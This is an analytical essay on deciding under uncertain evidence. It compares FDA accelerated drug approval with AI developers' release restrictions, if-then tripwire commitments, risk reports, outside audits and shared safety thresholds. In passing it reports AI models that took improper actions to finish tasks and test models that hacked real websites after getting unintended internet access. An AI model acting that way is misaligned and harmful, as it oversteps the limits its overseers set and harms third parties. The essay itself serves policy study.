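If the medians are close to the averages, patients got the 102 confirmed treatments sooner than if the FDA had waited, by about 316 years summed across the treatments, and the 31 withdrawn treatments were on sale for about 119 years in total. On these figures, early approval was worthwhile unless a year of selling a failed drug was more than about 2.7 times as bad as a year without a good one. For a disease as deadly as pancreatic cancer, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the harm of approving a useless drug at about a tenth of the harm of missing a good one.

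That calculation probably makes the program look better than it is. If all 34 unresolved uses turned out to be useless, and each stayed on sale only as long as the withdrawn ones did, the limit would fall from 2.7 to about 1.3. Full approval also does not always mean that patients live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It found evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30, while the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. Some of those drugs may still help in other ways, such as by easing symptoms.

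The main weakness is that a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had missed their trial deadlines, compared with 4 of 78 in China. It also examined 23 withdrawn US uses that the FDA had approved based on trials without a comparison group. These had stayed on the market for an average of five years, and one had stayed for more than ten.

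*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials showing a high benefit took a median of 2.34 years, compared with 3.91 years for the others. The drugs with the least benefit therefore tend to stay on provisional approval the longest. Companies may delay trials of weak drugs, but researchers also need less time to detect a large benefit.

A 2022 reform lets the FDA require a company to start the confirmatory trial before its drug gets accelerated approval. AJMC (2025) links this change to closer oversight of the program. Starting early should help because patients are less willing to join a trial, and risk getting a placebo, once they can buy the drug. Congress could go further and let the approval lapse at the deadline unless the company justified an extension. That would put the burden of proof back on the company, but patients doing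 well on a good drug could lose it because of a slow trial.

### The aducanumab case

In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted against aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One of its two main trials had suggested a small benefit and the other had not. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, which gave the drug a second chance after its ordinary evidence had failed to persuade the advisers. The early sign the agency relied on was that aducanumab cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease.

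RAPS reports that the inspector general of the US health department then announced an investigation, citing the advisers' vote and allegations that the FDA had internal scientific disputes and had been too close to industry. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three: aducanumab, the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, and Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, it had also used data and analyses outside the companies' original plans, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*.

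The investigators found a consistent approach for the other 21 drugs, so aducanumab was not typical. But Policy & Medicine (2025) notes that all three doubtful drugs continued to cause concern. Aducanumab and Makena eventually left the market, and eteplirsen's confirmatory trial ran late. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial early, so the study meant to justify the early approval never produced an answer.

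A provisional approval is easier to grant than a permanent one because officials can tell themselves that the next trial will catch any mistake. This is useful when a promising drug has incomplete evidence, but dangerous when the evidence is already discouraging, because officials are then postponing a refusal.

### Widening access in stages

A regulator can also start with close supervision and relax it as results come in. A pilot that began in Utah in 2026 lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments. Doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a sample.

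By the 3/p rule for trials without a failure, 100 patients without a mistake would rule out an error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 would rule out one above about 0.6%. Those limits are reasonable for common, mild mistakes, but a severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. The later checks are weaker, because doctors who looked at one decision in 20 would see a fault that affects 1% of prescriptions about once in every 2,000 patients. The count should also start again whenever the developer changes the AI, because the earlier results come from a different system.

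AI developers more often limit who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) express the effect of such a restriction as a multiplier. They estimate the yearly harm a model would add if anyone could use it through the developer's servers, then multiply that estimate by a number that depends on how the model is released. The multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access and less than 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

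Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks each year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. A publicly available model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, which adds $125 million of damage, for a total of $225 million. If restricting access multiplies the added damage by 0.1, it falls to $12.5 million, and a limit of $50 million would allow the restricted release but not the public one. The selected users get the benefits, but if the model was safe for the public, the false rejection denies those benefits to everyone else.

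The result depends heavily on the multiplier, which nobody has measured well. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative. A restriction can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

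Restricting customers also does little about harm that a model might do inside the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed this danger for Mythos Preview, which had shown a willingness to take improper actions to finish difficult tasks. It rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before.

By August 2026 Anthropic had a more capable model, which it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. Axios reports that staff used it heavily for coding and other work. Customers cannot misuse an unreleased model, but Anthropic still has to monitor what it does. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice serious trouble, because its tests had given models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three incidents the models hacked real websites, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its records after similar events at OpenAI.

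### Cheap action first

A developer can also vary its response with the strength of the evidence. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a conditional promise in which the developer must adopt strong protections, or delay, only if a model reaches a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise. The tripwire is the point at which that person, with the model's help, would have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree to the promise. Those who think the danger is far off expect the promise to require little more than running the tests.

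The first tests can be easy and take little effort to run, like those behind an inability argument. Once a model does well on them, the developer has a warning and can begin to prepare before the model reaches the tripwire.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends taking quick, cheap precautions as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, and reserving tripwires for risks that call for difficult or expensive protections. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. In principle, the expected harm the protections prevent should outweigh their downsides, including the delay to the model's benefits. AI-assisted fraud might not warrant a tripwire, because banks could improve their defenses after the first incidents.

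The cost-ratio rule shows why a low-cost response helps. Suppose a model has probability p of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. A filter costs 1 unit and prevents half the harm, while delaying the model costs 20 units and prevents all of it.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release without protection | 100p |
| Release with the filter | 1 + 50p |
| Delay | 20 |

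Without a filter, the developer should release the model if p is below 20% and delay it otherwise. If a filter is available, the developer should release the model without it when p is below 2%, add it when p is between 2% and 38%, and delay the model only when p is above 38%. Having the filter as an option lets the developer act on much weaker evidence and delay fewer harmless models.

This works only if the filter is as effective as the developer thinks. If it prevents 10% of the harm instead of half, the developer should delay once p passes about 21%. A developer that overestimates its filter will therefore release models it should have held back. If the developer requires stronger evidence before delaying, it also needs a way to get that evidence.

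Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless, because a controlled test is easier than the real world. But no better test would be available, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and take the costly precautions. The 2026 laboratory trial with novices resembled such a test, but too few people finished it to settle the question, and a developer that waits for a clear result from a test this noisy could wait indefinitely.

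Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president when he wrote these papers, and he later joined the company. By February 2026 he had changed his mind about how the costly stage should work. He had pictured a single line for models to cross, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to build support for worldwide action. He now thought this was a mistake, because a long period of uncertainty could separate the point where action is needed from the point where the evidence is persuasive. He had also expected companies to object to promises they could not keep, and had not foreseen that people would treat the early policies as binding.

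He still wanted companies to set themselves public safety targets, but no longer wanted them to commit in advance to pausing unilaterally. His revision keeps the easier early response, which is supported by good evidence, since Anthropic built stronger filters before it could show that it needed them. It leaves open what would make a company take the harder step if the evidence stayed ambiguous.

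### Reporting a danger without having to stop

Anthropic's Risk Reports try to relieve the pressure Karnofsky felt to find the company's models harmless, by separating the finding from the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains from each danger after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models would make the world nearly as dangerous without it.

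A bad finding does not usually stop a release, but it can change who has to approve one. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, Anthropic's board and oversight trust must approve the report as well as the chief executive. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. At least 200 employees see the full report, which makes it harder to hide a serious problem from everyone who might object.

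The first reports suggest that Anthropic has become more willing to publish bad news. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also corrected its February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms. The Next Web notes that it is unusual for one safety report to correct another. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the reports but decided he was wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. Outsiders can't know what the company left out, and it might have been as open under the old policy.

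GovAI raises the most important objection. A pause would show that a company considered the danger serious, and might prompt governments to act. A report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway will not cause the same reaction. Anthropic's August report partly fits this concern, since the company raised its estimate of the risk but did not slow its development broadly. But this is a weak test, because a rise from "very low" to "low" might not have called for a slowdown under any reasonable rule.

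Whether honest reports are worth more than a strict penalty depends on what people do with them. Suppose a company has 10 dangerous models. If it must stop any model found to be dangerous, its assessors admit that 3 of them are. If a finding carries no penalty, they admit that 9 are. The second system prevents more harm only if the response to each admission, such as a better filter or closer monitoring, prevents more than a third of that model's harm.

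A company could attach smaller but certain consequences to a bad finding, such as an outside review or a month's delay. These would give assessors less reason to avoid the finding than an indefinite pause would. Anthropic has done only a little of this. An outside review is compulsory only if the oversight trust asks for one, or if a report on a model past the automated-research threshold is heavily redacted. The trust did not ask for one for the August report. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but is itself the judge of whether it has done so.

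### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. The auditors would examine a whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth and highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, they recommend the second, in which auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

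Most of the proposed rules guard against false acceptances. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors could choose their own measurements and would protect their criteria against gaming.

To protect against false rejections, the company gets a formal chance to correct factual mistakes without influencing the conclusions. This would help a developer whose safe model failed because the auditor misunderstood a test, but not one whose safe model was hard to prove safe, because the auditor would have made no factual mistake. An audit improves the evidence and makes it harder to misread, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

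The conclusions would also expire automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. This keeps people from relying on an old result when a new danger appears, but a developer that updates its models every few weeks could spend much of its time under review unless auditors automated some of the checks.

Outside assessment has been tried across several rival companies at least once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. METR stated that, except where noted, it had not removed any information important to its conclusions. The companies took part voluntarily, so the exercise shows that competitors can accept the same examiner, but it does not show that a reluctant company would.

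Independence is hard to arrange in such a small field. An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Karnofsky has pointed out that the nonprofits best qualified to review Anthropic also have a conflict of interest, because many of the company's employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to those nonprofits. An auditor blamed only for the dangers it misses may instead reject too much, as critics say the FDA does. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises the accountants of US public companies. It could look for both kinds of mistake if it recorded the models that auditors delayed as well as those they passed.

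### A common minimum standard

Even good auditors cannot compare companies that use different thresholds. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared way to measure it, with each company free to be stricter. If every competitor must meet the same minimum, a careful developer is no longer the only one harmed by false rejections.

They tried to work out such a minimum for three dangers by comparing the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

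| Danger | What the minimum would measure | How far the method gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Extra harm expected per year | Possible, but many of the inputs are guesses |
| Biological weapons | Extra harm expected per year | Too little evidence to set a number |
| Automated AI research | Change in the pace of AI progress | Workable, and consistent with all three companies' wording |

The three companies' policies on cyberattacks, for example, leave much to reconcile. OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold with no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from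 its policy in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for them.

Converting everything into expected harm would make the lines comparable, but the estimates are rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. If a regulator set the limit at a 1% increase in damage, the limit would be $5 billion on the central estimate, but could be from $1 billion to $10 billion across the range. A developer under pressure to release a model would have good reason to argue for the higher limit.

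A common minimum can also spread a mistake. If one company sets its threshold too low, its customers can go elsewhere, but if every company has to use that threshold, the false rejections affect the whole market. For biological weapons, where the evidence is weakest, a number chosen today could easily be wrong in either direction, so Anterola and colleagues were right to leave the number blank. Until there is better evidence, regulators could still require every company to run the same tests and publish the results, which would produce some of the missing data.

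### What the law requires so far

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a definition of catastrophe, which Anterola and colleagues summarize as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California law makes large developers publish a framework and follow it, and calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A European Union code of practice spells out the AI Act's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models and also calls for safety reports. GovAI thinks Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the California and EU reports.

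Two companies can agree that 50 deaths would be a catastrophe and still choose different tests, thresholds and levels of tolerable doubt. These laws therefore make a company's promises easier to see and riskier to break, but they mostly leave the company to decide how strict its tests are.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises from being legally binding. Anthropic meets its legal duties through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, and Mowshowitz wonders whether it chose those words to avoid violating the California and New York laws. If so, fear of penalties has weakened the company's written promises, though it may still try just as hard to keep them.

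Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises were unlikely to keep the risks low and that developers would eventually need stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. He later observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require something developers already do than something nobody has tried. Filters and published risk reports are therefore likely to become legal requirements well before pausing does.
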